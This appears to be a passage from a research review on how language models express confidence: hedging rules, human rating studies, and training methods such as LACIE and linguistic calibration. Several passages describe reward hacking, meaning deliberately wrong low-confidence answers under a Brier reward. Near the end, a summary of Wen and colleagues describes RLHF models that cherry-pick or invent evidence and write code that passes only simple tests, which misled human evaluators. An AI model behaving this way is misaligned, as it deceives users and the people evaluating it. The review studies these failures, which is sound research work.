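Researchers have shown that reward models penalize hedging, that training with them can inflate stated confidence, that models rate answers higher when the answers are presented as their own, and that readers rely on unhedged statements. They have not measured how much each contributes to the gap between a model's probabilities and the confidence readers perceive in its explanations. Measuring this would require changing one cause at a time in the same open model and having people rate the text it produces.

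| Possible cause | Comparison | Expected result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | An ordinary reward model against one that scores hedged and plain versions of an answer alike | Readers rate the first model's answers higher |
| Commitment | Reasons written after the answer against reasons written before it | Readers rate answers higher when the reasons come after |
| Incentives to guess | Training with no penalty for wrong answers against training with one | The first model abstains less; readers also rate its answers higher if the incentive affects tone |
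| Conversational conventions | The same text with and without a warning that the system never expresses doubt | Readers give lower ratings after the warning |

Researchers should compare models on answers with similar internal confidence, measured before each model writes any explanation. Otherwise one version could sound surer simply because training had raised its probabilities. Writing the reasons first can also change the answer, so the test of commitment should include only questions where the answer stays the same.

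Running the commitment test on the same model before and after preference training would be especially useful. If reasons written after the answer sounded surer in both versions, commitment would be a separate cause, and correcting the reward model would leave part of the problem unsolved. If the effect appeared only after preference training, the one-sided explanations would more likely be a habit that raters had rewarded.

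## Does matching the wording to internal confidence close the gap?

Developers could work around a model's tendency to sound too sure by using doubtful wording in explanations when its internal confidence is low and assured wording when it is high. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated this approach, it closed between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap and at least about half of the calibration gap. The approach can only be as good as the confidence signal it uses, and a later experiment with a poor signal found little or no benefit.

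### Do readers respond to hedges?

Matching the wording to internal confidence can work only if readers notice hedges and interpret them in roughly the same way. In Experiment 2 of Steyvers and colleagues, the 179 participants gave the lowest ratings after "not sure", higher ones after "somewhat sure" and the highest after "sure". This order held for all three models, with a Bayes factor above 100 for every step.

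Participants also agreed moderately well with one another. The researchers averaged each person's ratings for each of the nine combinations of wording and length, then correlated these averages between pairs of people. The mean correlation was .55 for GPT-3.5, .55 for PaLM 2 and .34 for GPT-4o-mini. Each average came from only four or five ratings, so chance alone would have kept the correlations well below 1.

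People may have responded to more than the hedge. A model that has to explain why it is unsure tends to give reasons for doubt, and those reasons could also lower a reader's rating.

### A rule for choosing the wording

The simulated system uses two thresholds, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, to turn internal confidence $p$ into one of the three wordings:

$$
\text{wording} =
\begin{cases}
\text{"not sure"} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\
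\text{"somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\
\text{"sure"} & \text{if } p > \theta_2
\end{cases}
$$

The thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 and 0.70 for PaLM 2, and 0.50 and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. An internal confidence of 0.60 is below GPT-3.5's lower threshold, so the explanation begins "I am not sure", even though the model assigns the answer a better than even chance of being right. At 0.80, the explanation begins "I am sure".

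The researchers reused the ratings from Experiment 2, where different people had seen the same answer with different wordings, so nobody in the study saw a set of explanations chosen this way. If GPT-3.5's confidence in an answer was 0.48, they kept the ratings from people who had seen the "not sure" version and discarded the others. This left about a third of the ratings, or roughly 13 per person.

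### How much of the gap closed?

The table compares readers of default explanations in Experiment 1 with the ratings that fitted the rule.

| Model | Perceived ECE | Calibration gap closed | Perceived AUC | Discrimination gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .264 → .150 | 71% | .589 → .694 | 65% |
| PaLM 2 | .291 → .225 | 48% | .602 → .652 | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | .165 → .111 | all of it | .593 → .689 | 51% |

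With GPT-4o-mini, participants ended up better calibrated than the model, whose ECE was .141. The Bayes factors for the increases in AUC were above 100 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini and 6.5 for PaLM 2. Judging the model's answers more accurately did not help participants choose more correct answers themselves.

The fall in ECE is weaker evidence for matching than the rise in AUC, because hedging at random could also have lowered ECE. Suppose Dana gives every answer a 75% chance of being correct, and 55% of them are. If the chatbot hedges everything and her ratings all fall to 55%, her ECE drops from .20 to 0, but she still can't tell which answers are wrong. Readers in Experiment 1 overestimated the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 by at least 17 points, so almost anything that made readers more doubtful would have improved their calibration. Shorter texts could have contributed too, since many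 of the matched explanations gave few reasons or none.

AUC rises only if people lower their ratings more for wrong answers than for right ones. Before the researchers filtered the ratings, AUC in Experiment 2 was lower than with default explanations. The increase to between .65 and .69 therefore came from matching the wording to confidence, not just from hedging.

### Rewriting the same explanation

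Experiment 3 repeated the test with 81 new participants and a different way of changing the wording. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 to rewrite each of their default explanations from Experiment 1 as if they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure. The unsure version of GPT-3.5's explanation about the colliding carts starts "I am not entirely sure, but I believe", then repeats the original physics almost word for word.

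For ratings that fitted the rule, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of .158 and an AUC of .678, and PaLM 2 had an ECE of .195 and an AUC of .689. Rewriting closed 55% of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5 and 60% for PaLM 2. This experiment had no short versions, so brevity can't explain the improvement. If the other rewritten explanations kept their reasons as the carts example did, new reasons for doubt can't explain much of it either.

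PaLM 2 benefited much less than GPT-3.5 in Experiment 2 but slightly more in Experiment 3, so the differences between models in the table above are probably not reliable. A reasonable summary is that matching closed about half of the discrimination gap in these simulations.

### How far can the simulation be trusted?

The researchers chose the thresholds with the best combination of ECE and AUC, using the same ratings they used to report the results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from thresholds that happened to suit this sample. Choosing the thresholds on some of the questions and measuring the gaps on the rest would be a fairer test.

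The improvement depends on the choice of thresholds. In a sensitivity analysis for GPT-3.5 in Experiment 2, the average AUC across all the threshold pairs tested was .649 and the average ECE was .203. Even an arbitrary pair would have closed about 37% of the discrimination gap and 38% of the calibration gap on average. This estimate is probably pessimistic, since the pairs included extreme ones that lead to hedging almost everything or almost nothing. But only 52% of the pairs gave at least moderate evidence of a higher AUC than with default explanations.

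Users of a live system might also come to rely on well-matched wording more than participants in Experiment 2 did, especially if they sometimes found out the right answers. They might also stop noticing the hedges, or stop using a chatbot that sounded unsure too often. Filtering old ratings can't show any of these effects.

### What three levels leave out

Three phrases can't convey everything in a probability. To see how much this matters, suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and its confidence is spread evenly between 0.25 and 1, roughly as in the multiple-choice experiments. The table shows the AUC that a reader would achieve if they knew nothing about the subject and ranked answers only by the confidence the model communicates.

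| What the reader sees | AUC |
|---|---|
| The exact probability | .77 |
| Three phrases, thresholds 0.50 and 0.75 | .74 |
| Three phrases, thresholds 0.65 and 0.75 | .72 |
| Two phrases, threshold 0.65 | .70 |

With GPT-3.5's thresholds, the reader loses about .05 of AUC. The actual readers of GPT-3.5's matched explanations had an AUC .057 below the model's .751. Most of the remaining discrimination gap could therefore come from having only three phrases, rather than from people ignoring them. The middle phrase adds little here because it covers only a narrow range of confidence. More phrases or more widely spaced thresholds might help if readers can tell the phrases apart.

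Even perfect wording could not raise this reader's AUC above the model's own. To do better, the reader would need another source of information, such as knowledge of the subject or a mistake they notice in the explanation.

### What if the signal is poor?

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested a rule that a real system could use. A person described puzzle pieces to GPT-4.1, which had to pick the right one from 24 similar pieces it could see. The 210 participants read recordings of these exchanges. They rated how likely each chosen piece was to be correct and how confident the AI sounded, then said whether they would accept the choice. In the four conditions below, they could not see the puzzle board.

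In two conditions, the researchers added hedges. One set of hedges used the answer key and marked about half of the wrong choices and none of the right ones. The other depended on the model's own uncertainty. The model stated how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and the researchers measured how spread out these probabilities were with their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{24} p_i \ln p_i$$

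Entropy $H$ is 0 when one piece has all the probability and about 3.18 when all 24 pieces are equally likely. The rule added a hedge when $H$ exceeded 1.34, slightly below the entropy of an even split among four pieces. The AUC column is calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Message | AI sounded confident (0–100) | Piece seemed correct (0–100) | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted | AUC |
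|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.5 | 77.6 | 79.0% | 78.3% | .50 |
| With a precise description of the piece | 85.7 | 67.3 | 78.6% | 57.1% | .61 |
| Description, hedges from the answer key | 58.5 | 56.1 | 73.7% | 36.4% | .69 |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 56.6 | 61.5 | 60.1% | 50.2% | .55 |

Both kinds of hedge made the AI sound about equally unsure. Hedges based on the answer key helped people reject wrong choices, but hedges based on the model's uncertainty mostly made them accept fewer choices, both correct and wrong. When one of these hedges was attached to a correct choice, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. The evidence for harm is limited, though, because people's ability to tell correct choices from wrong ones showed no statistically significant difference between these hedges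 and the description alone.

The rule failed mainly because its signal, the model's stated probabilities, was poor. On the choices used in the study, the signal's AUC was .50, no better than guessing. Of the hedges the rule added, 69% fell on wrong choices, but 64% of all the choices were wrong. Many models have better signals on ordinary questions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* cites an average AUC of .79 across 30 combinations of model and task for a method that compares the meanings of sampled answers.

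GPT-4.1's token probabilities averaged .97 over the larger set of recordings, although only 53% of its choices were right. With the thresholds for GPT-3.5, nearly every choice would probably have come with "I am sure". Developers therefore need to set the thresholds separately for each model, and probably for each kind of task. Adjusting the temperature lowered GPT-4.1's average to .53 and greatly improved calibration, but slightly reduced the AUC, from .644 to .623.

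Precise descriptions made people less convinced that the piece was correct, but did not change how confident the AI sounded to them. Readers can evidently doubt an answer more without thinking that the model sounds less confident.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

In an earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of phrasing a hedge by asking 404 people yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, and a fourth group had no AI. For one group, the AI hedged half of its answers in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me"), and for another it hedged half impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). Whether the AI hedged an answer was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Participants could open links in the answers or search the internet.

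| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more questions correctly, and both changes were statistically significant. Randomly placed hedges lowered AUC in Experiment 2, but they may have helped in Kim and colleagues' study because participants could check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

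People in that group were nearly as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). The hedges may have made them more careful in general. That extra care is useful when an AI is wrong half the time, but with a more accurate AI, random hedges would mostly waste people's time. The group with first-person hedges was also less willing to use the system again.

The researchers found smaller, statistically non-significant effects for impersonal hedges. This doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better, because the direct comparison between the two groups showed no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. Comparing answers within each group even suggests a larger effect on agreement for impersonal hedges, which lowered it by 14 points (from 84.7% to 70.9%), while first-person hedges lowered it by 6 (from 79.5% to 73.4%). Microsoft's design guidance, *Linguistic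 uncertainty expressions*, nevertheless recommends first-person hedges based on this experiment. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with actual users.

Participants disagreed about why the AI had hedged. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought it had been unable to answer the question properly. A few thought it had hedged to avoid liability, appear more human or comply with rules about medical advice. A reader who takes a hedge for a legal disclaimer has little reason to doubt that particular answer.

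### Do people agree on what a phrase means?

Small changes in wording may matter a lot. In the experiments with the fictional assistant Marvin, Zhou and colleagues recorded how many people relied on the answer when it began with each phrase.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
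| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The order is plausible, but 25 people per phrase are too few to show that "fairly sure" is stronger than "pretty sure". A large gap, such as the one between 4% and 52%, is much more reliable.

A larger collection of ratings suggests that people often disagree. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four models write expressions at five intended levels of confidence. Online workers then scored 10,000 of these expressions from 0 to 100, five times each. For each level, the researchers averaged the scores of workers who had followed the instructions carefully, and accepted only scores within one standard deviation of that average. About 68% would have passed if all the scores had followed the same bell curve, but only 12,762 of the 50,000 (26%)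 did.

Careless scoring explains some of this spread, since some workers scored a refusal to answer as 100 instead of 0. The models may also have written expressions that did not convey the intended level of confidence. Even so, developers should not assume that all readers will assign the same number to a freely worded hedge.

Using a few familiar phrases could limit the problem. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people interpret "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" similarly enough for these phrases to be used in standard scales in medicine and intelligence work. A chatbot could use such a scale to describe the chance that its answer is correct. But "unlikely" would sound strange next to an answer the chatbot had just given, so it might need different words for the lower levels.

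### The same hedge in another language

A rule tuned on English speakers may not work for speakers of other languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Participants did much the same task as in the Marvin experiments, with questions in both of their languages.

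The same people relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones whenever the reply contained an expression of certainty or doubt, including weak ones such as "I think". Reliance on French and German hedges did not differ significantly from reliance on English ones. Japanese speakers often hedge as a matter of style, so they may take a hedge as weaker evidence that the speaker is unsure. The study used only five weak expressions per language, so some of the difference could come from the choice of phrases.

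GPT-4o followed the same convention. When Rathi and colleagues prompted it to include an expression of certainty or doubt, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak, compared with about 4% in English. This did not protect Japanese readers from strongly worded mistakes. The researchers multiplied how often people relied on strong expressions by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used them:

$$\text{English: } 0.663 \times 0.113 = 0.075 \qquad \text{Japanese: } 0.789 \times 0.149 = 0.117$$

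By this estimate, a reader would rely on a wrong answer in 7.5% of strongly worded replies in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which is reasonable only if they can't tell which answers are wrong. A chatbot might need stronger hedges in Japanese than in English to reduce reliance by the same amount, or it might need to explicitly suggest checking the answer.

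### Could the model choose its own hedges?

Telling a model to hedge when it is unsure would be simpler, and it helps somewhat. Tao and colleagues used a small model trained on the human ratings to score how confident each GPT-5-mini answer sounded from its wording. They then compared these scores with the agreement among several sampled answers.

| Test | AUC of wording, ordinary prompt | AUC of wording, told to hedge | AUC of agreement among samples |
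|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | .759 | .808 | .726 |
| NQ-Open | .543 | .602 | .708 |
| PopQA | .567 | .665 | .808 |

The instruction made the wording more informative on all three tests, but on NQ-Open and PopQA the hedges still revealed much less than repeated sampling could. SimpleQA was an exception, perhaps partly because the researchers counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so a model scores better if it declines questions it would get wrong.

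Models also use the same hedge for different levels of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. It measured a model's confidence in a statement by how often the model's other sampled responses contradicted it, then calculated the average confidence for each hedge. With GPT-5, predicting confidence from these averages gave an error of 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 26 points on questions from other sets. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were only 8 and 12 points, but its average confidence varied little between hedges.

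Most models ranked their hedges fairly consistently across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from .88 to .27 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged statements. A user who learns what "probably" means from a model's answers about history may therefore misread the word in its answers about chemistry.

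An external system can apply the same scale everywhere. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the three fixed wordings with a large collection of hedges. A panel of language models rates how confident statements sound with each hedge, and the system stores the average and spread of these ratings. The spread matters because two hedges can have the same average even when the raters disagree much more about one of them.

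To process a new answer, the system starts from a confidence estimate $\mu$, which can come from token probabilities, agreement among samples or the original wording. It then corrects the estimate with a formula fitted to past answers:

$$\mu' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b)}}$$

For example, if $w = 0.5$ and $b = -0.3$, an estimate of 0.95 becomes 0.76 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.60. The system looks up hedges whose ratings are closest to the corrected value and its spread, and another model rewrites the answer with them. As long as $w$ is positive, the correction keeps the answers in the same order, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination.

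Yeh and colleagues tested the system with five open models on three sets of questions and report that it improved calibration by up to 58%. But a panel of language models rated how confident the rewritten answers sounded, and human readers may interpret the same hedges differently.

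## Can models be trained so that listeners judge them correctly?

Choosing the wording after the fact requires a confidence estimate and often a second model for every reply. Developers could instead train the model to write answers that people judge correctly. In the first clear test, people accepted about half as many wrong answers after the model was trained this way, and almost as many right ones as before. But the test had only five participants, and the researchers had screened them for responding to tone in the expected way.

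### Two targets for training

A developer can train a model to state a confidence that matches its accuracy, or to write answers that leave readers with the right confidence, whatever the wording. Suppose a model writes "I'm fairly confident" on answers that are right 60% of the time, and readers take the phrase to mean 85%. A researcher who scored the phrase as 60% would find the model well calibrated, but its readers would trust it too much.

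With either target, the reward must not favor bad answers. Suppose a model states a confidence $c$ and receives $-(1-c)^2$ if its answer is right and $-c^2$ if it is wrong, which is the Brier score with its sign reversed. A model with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 0.6, which earns −0.24 on average. But it can earn almost 0, the maximum, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence near zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can happen on ordinary question sets. An extra point for each correct answer removes the incentive. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right, and says so, then earns on average

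$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,p^2 = p^2,$$

which is always better than a deliberate mistake and increases with the chance of being right.

### How LACIE trains against a listener

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models using a listener's judgment of how confident their answers sounded. They had a small open model, Mistral-7B, write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions and convey how sure it was. They told a second copy, acting as the listener, to pretend it knew nothing about the world and to accept an answer if it sounded confident.

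Before the listener saw a reply, a script replaced the answer in it with a placeholder. Without this step, the listener accepted most answers from its own model, apparently because it relied on its existing knowledge. The researchers counted a reply as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above 0.66, the median for the training data.

They then ranked the replies to each question. The question below comes from the paper, but the replies and probabilities are invented. The right answer is *Dangerous Minds*.

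| Reply to "What Michelle Pfeiffer movie got a boost from the Coolio song Gangsta's Paradise?" | Correct? | Listener | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*Dangerous Minds*. The song was on the soundtrack." | Yes | Accepts (0.85) | Joint best |
| "Maybe a Batman film? I'm really not sure." | No | Rejects (0.20) | Joint best |
| "No idea, but I'll guess *Dangerous Minds*." | Yes | Rejects (0.15) | Third |
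| "*I'm Your Woman*. I remember the song from the trailer." | No | Accepts (0.90) | Worst |

These four replies make five pairs in which one reply ranks above the other. The full training set had 13,785 pairs, with equal numbers of each of these five types. The researchers used them for direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs without a separate reward model. For a question $x$ with a better reply $w$ and a worse reply $l$, the loss is

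$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi_0(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l \mid x)}{\pi_0(l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls when the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one.

One of the five pairs ranks the hedged guess about Batman above the hedged guess of *Dangerous Minds*, so the model learns to prefer a wrong answer to a right one when both sound unsure. A model could therefore tie for the top rank every time by giving deliberately wrong, hesitant answers. This makes reward hacking possible in principle, but the results show little sign of it, since accuracy on the questions the models answered didn't fall.

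### Results with the simulated listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,000 new trivia questions, using the same listener as in training. The table shows each base model before and after training.

| Model | AUC | ECE | Questions not answered | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | .54 → .74 | .15 → .12 | 1% → 25% | 59% → 60% |
| Llama3-8B | .57 → .72 | .19 → .12 | 13% → 35% | 56% → 61% |
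| Llama3-70B | .53 → .80 | .27 → .14 | 13% → 33% | 66% → 69% |

LACIE raised AUC by an average of 20.7 points. The researchers also trained the same models to prefer correct answers without taking the listener into account. LACIE's AUC was an average of 13.3 points higher than with this training, so most of the gain came from including the listener. LACIE also raised AUC for chat versions of the three models, by an average of 12.7 points.

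The drawback was that the trained base models declined to answer many more questions, although the training data contained no examples of declining. The original models had answered between 33% and 47% of those declined questions correctly, so users would lose many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

Abstention may also account for part of the higher AUC. The researchers left abstentions out of ECE but don't mention leaving them out of AUC. If they counted each abstention as a wrong answer that the listener rated below every right answer, Mistral-7B could reach .74 overall with an AUC of only about .52 on the questions it answered. But abstention is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The chat version of Llama3-70B declined only 4.6% of questions after training, up from 2.3%. Under the same assumption, its AUC on the questions it answered would still have risen from about .57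 to .64.

### Results with human listeners

The human test used 100 trivia questions, each with one answer from the original Mistral-7B and one from the trained version. Five people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, decided whether to accept each answer as if it came from a teammate. The researchers dropped questions whose answers participants already knew, which left 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one. The AUC column is calculated from the acceptance rates.

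| Mistral-7B | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 (84%) | 32 of 42 (76%) | .54 |
| After training | 30 of 37 (81%) | 17 of 41 (41%) | .70 |

The drop in wrong answers accepted is statistically significant. Acceptance of right answers barely changed, which suggests the hedges did more than make people cautious. The gain in AUC is a little over two standard errors if the judgements were independent, but they probably weren't entirely independent, because they came from just five people. The human test also didn't include answers from the model trained only for correctness, so it can't show how much the listener added.

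On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, training raised the share of truthful answers from 27% to 55% but lowered the share of informative ones from 99% to 90%, as judged by other models. The trained model also hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail when it was right. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered "December", gave its confidence as 100% and added "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers acknowledge that users may find this tone off-putting.

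### Long answers that support a forecast

LACIE evaluates one short answer at a time, but a paragraph may contain many claims with different chances of being right. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a model calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. This definition doesn't require a single confidence for the whole paragraph.

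"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" describes training Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first, the model wrote eight paragraphs on a topic, and Claude 2 merged them into one that expressed confidence in each claim according to how often it appeared. A claim found in most of the paragraphs might be introduced with "I am fairly sure" or given a percentage. Training on 10,000 of these summaries taught the model to express confidence this way by itself.

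The second stage was reinforcement learning with a simulated reader. For a question $x$ and a paragraph $z$, the reader $f$ gives a probability to each answer it finds in the paragraph. If the correct answer is $y$, the reward is

$$\log f(x,z)_y - \lambda\,\Bigl|\,1 - \sum_{y'} f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr|.$$

The first term is highest on average when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. If a paragraph leads the reader to give 60% to the right answer, it scores log 0.6, or −0.51. If it leads the reader to give 100% to a wrong answer, it scores about −9.2, where the researchers capped the penalty. Giving a wrong answer on purpose doesn't raise the score, even if the answer sounds hesitant, because the score depends only on the probability the reader gives to the right answer.

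The second term is needed because the simulated reader scores each answer separately. Without this term, a badly written paragraph might lead the reader to give 90% to each of three different answers, and would score well whichever was right. Those probabilities add up to 2.7, so with $\lambda = 5$, the researchers' setting, the penalty is 8.5. A further penalty kept the model close to its first-stage version so that it would not exploit other weaknesses of the reader.

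The table compares the results on trivia with those of the same base model trained only to give correct answers.

| Training | Accuracy, human readers | ECE, human readers | ECE, simulated reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| For correctness only | 59.6% | .404 | .367 |
| First stage | 57.4% | .163 | .166 |
| Both stages | 60.1% | .116 | .108 |

Calibration improved greatly without a loss of accuracy. With the simulated reader, it also improved on subjects outside the training data, but by less. Expected calibration error was .213 on school and college science, compared with .439 for the model trained only for correctness, and .342 on biomedical questions, compared with .620.

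Band and colleagues told their readers to take the text literally and ignore what they knew about the subject, so the human figures don't measure perceived confidence as Steyvers and colleagues did in their experiments on default explanations. The readers also received the correct answer, because they had to report whether the paragraph's main answer was right as well as how much confidence the paragraph gave it. When a paragraph didn't state any confidence, they apparently reported almost complete certainty. That would explain why the ECE of .404 for the model trained for correctness equals one minus its accuracy of .596.

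Ordinary readers take a model's words less literally. In the earlier trivia experiment with GPT-4o-mini, readers would have had an ECE of .37 if they had been completely certain of every answer, but their actual ECE was .165. The improvement for people reading naturally could therefore be much smaller than the drop from .404 to .116 suggests. Band and colleagues do show that people can extract well-calibrated probabilities from the trained model's text, though they note that many of its confidence statements are plain percentages, which makes this easier.

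### Training the stated number

Later work has mostly returned to the model's stated confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model that learns to state its confidence on some questions can also do so on others. They sampled ten answers to each training question and took the share that agreed with the most common answer, $s$. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right, $a(s)$, and trained the model to state

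$$\hat{c} = a(s) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction. For example, eight matching answers out of ten on hard exam questions might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. The loss was ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards the model for giving high probability to the target text, here the most common answer followed by $\hat{c}$.

GPT-4.1-mini improved on both measures when tested on new questions from the same sources as the training data. On grade-school mathematics, AUC rose from .53 to .76 and ECE fell from .75 to .04. The initial ECE was so high partly because the researchers had removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed. The remaining questions were harder, and an overconfident model does especially badly on them.

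The next table shows results in three areas where the model had no training. The last two columns are for a model that also learned to compare two questions and pick the one it was more likely to get right.

| Test | AUC before | AUC after | ECE before | ECE after | AUC, both tasks | ECE, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | .67 | .73 | .10 | .18 | .76 | .13 |
| Medicine | .71 | .75 | .23 | .18 | .79 | .15 |
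| Law | .58 | .63 | .33 | .20 | .66 | .15 |

Discrimination improved modestly in every area, but calibration on misconceptions got worse. Training a model only to compare questions did not make it better at stating its confidence in a single answer, or vice versa. So it is risky to assume that a model trained to give good percentages will also hedge well in prose, although the study didn't test prose. It scored the numbers against answer keys and did not have people read the output.

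In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly trained models to match the confidence they state for each sentence to how consistently their other sampled responses support it, rather than to how listeners judge it. The reward also included smaller terms for accuracy, ordinary calibration and format.

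Their new idea was to reward the model for knowing how well it had done. After writing a response, the model predicts what share of its confidence statements are faithful. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction and $F_{\text{gold}}$ the measured share, the quality of the self-assessment is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2.$$

During training, the model writes several responses to each question, and the method compares each response's faithfulness with the group average. When a response is more faithful than average, the method multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by $1 + Z$. Suppose three of a response's four confidence statements are faithful. If the model predicts that 55% are, $Z$ is 0.96 and the multiplier is 1.96. If it predicts 0%, the multiplier is about 1.44. Responses that are less faithful than average get no multiplier, so a model can't get a bonus by correctly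 predicting that it did badly.

Averaged over ten tests, faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from .60 to .84 for Llama-3.1-8B and from .54 to .83 for Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning without the self-assessment reached .77 for Llama and .51 for Qwen. GPT-5 scored .61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro .70 with a prompt designed to improve faithfulness. Another model then turned the numerical confidence levels into verbal hedges, with almost no loss of faithfulness.

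Steyvers, Belem and Smyth trained GPT-4.1-mini to report its agreement $s$ directly, without converting it to accuracy. AUC stayed about the same, but ECE was .37 instead of .04 on mathematics and .23 instead of .08 on trivia. A model trained only to report its internal confidence faithfully can therefore pass its overconfidence on to its readers.

People who judged some of the output in the study by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues preferred its hedges to those of an earlier method at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. But they rated the quality of the writing, and the study did not test whether the hedges helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

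### Could a model learn to persuade its listener?

Training a model to influence what listeners believe might also make it better at misleading them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this effect when they trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated human evaluations. People had three minutes to judge each answer. Training raised approval by 6 points but barely changed correctness. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

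In programming, models were rewarded for passing each program's two simplest tests, which resembled how human evaluators tended to check code. Approval rose by 14 points, again with little change in correctness, and the share of faulty programs that people accepted rose by 18 points. The models never interacted with these people, but could mislead them because the simulated evaluator they had learned to exploit shared the weaknesses of real ones.

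Unlike this training, LACIE and the method of Band and colleagues check answers against a key and penalize wrong answers that convince the listener. This safeguard works only where developers have a reliable key. Trivia questions have one, but many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to change jobs, do not. If developers rewarded models for human approval on those questions, they could bring back the problem that Wen and colleagues found.

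Even with a key, a model could learn signals that work on the simulated listener but not on people, such as a phrase that the listener treats as doubt but most readers ignore. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used the same listener for training and for the automatic test, so that test could not have revealed this problem. Their human test is somewhat reassuring, since the AUC was .70 for people and .74 for the listener, although the two figures come from different sets of questions.

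But the people in that test may have resembled the simulated listener more than typical users do. To take part, they had to pass a four-question trial by accepting or rejecting answers as the researchers expected, with two answers that sounded confident and two that sounded clearly unsure. Band and colleagues selected 15 of 117 candidates this way, then dropped five whose readings had come to differ too much from Claude's. Such screening removes careless workers, but it also removes people who read hedges in unusual ways. Readers often disagree about what a hedge means, and a single listener with one threshold can't capture that variety.

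Confidently wrong answers are the most likely to mislead. A model trained with LACIE learns to support answers it is sure of with details and an authoritative tone, and it could do the same for its confident mistakes. Training might then reduce the number of wrong answers people accept while making the remaining ones harder to doubt. People accepted fewer of the trained Mistral-7B's wrong answers overall, but the researchers didn't report the results separately for confident mistakes. To check this directly, researchers could take questions that a model gets wrong with high internal confidence both before and after training, and compare how often unscreened readers accept the two versions.

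## Do scores, labels and highlighting work better than words?

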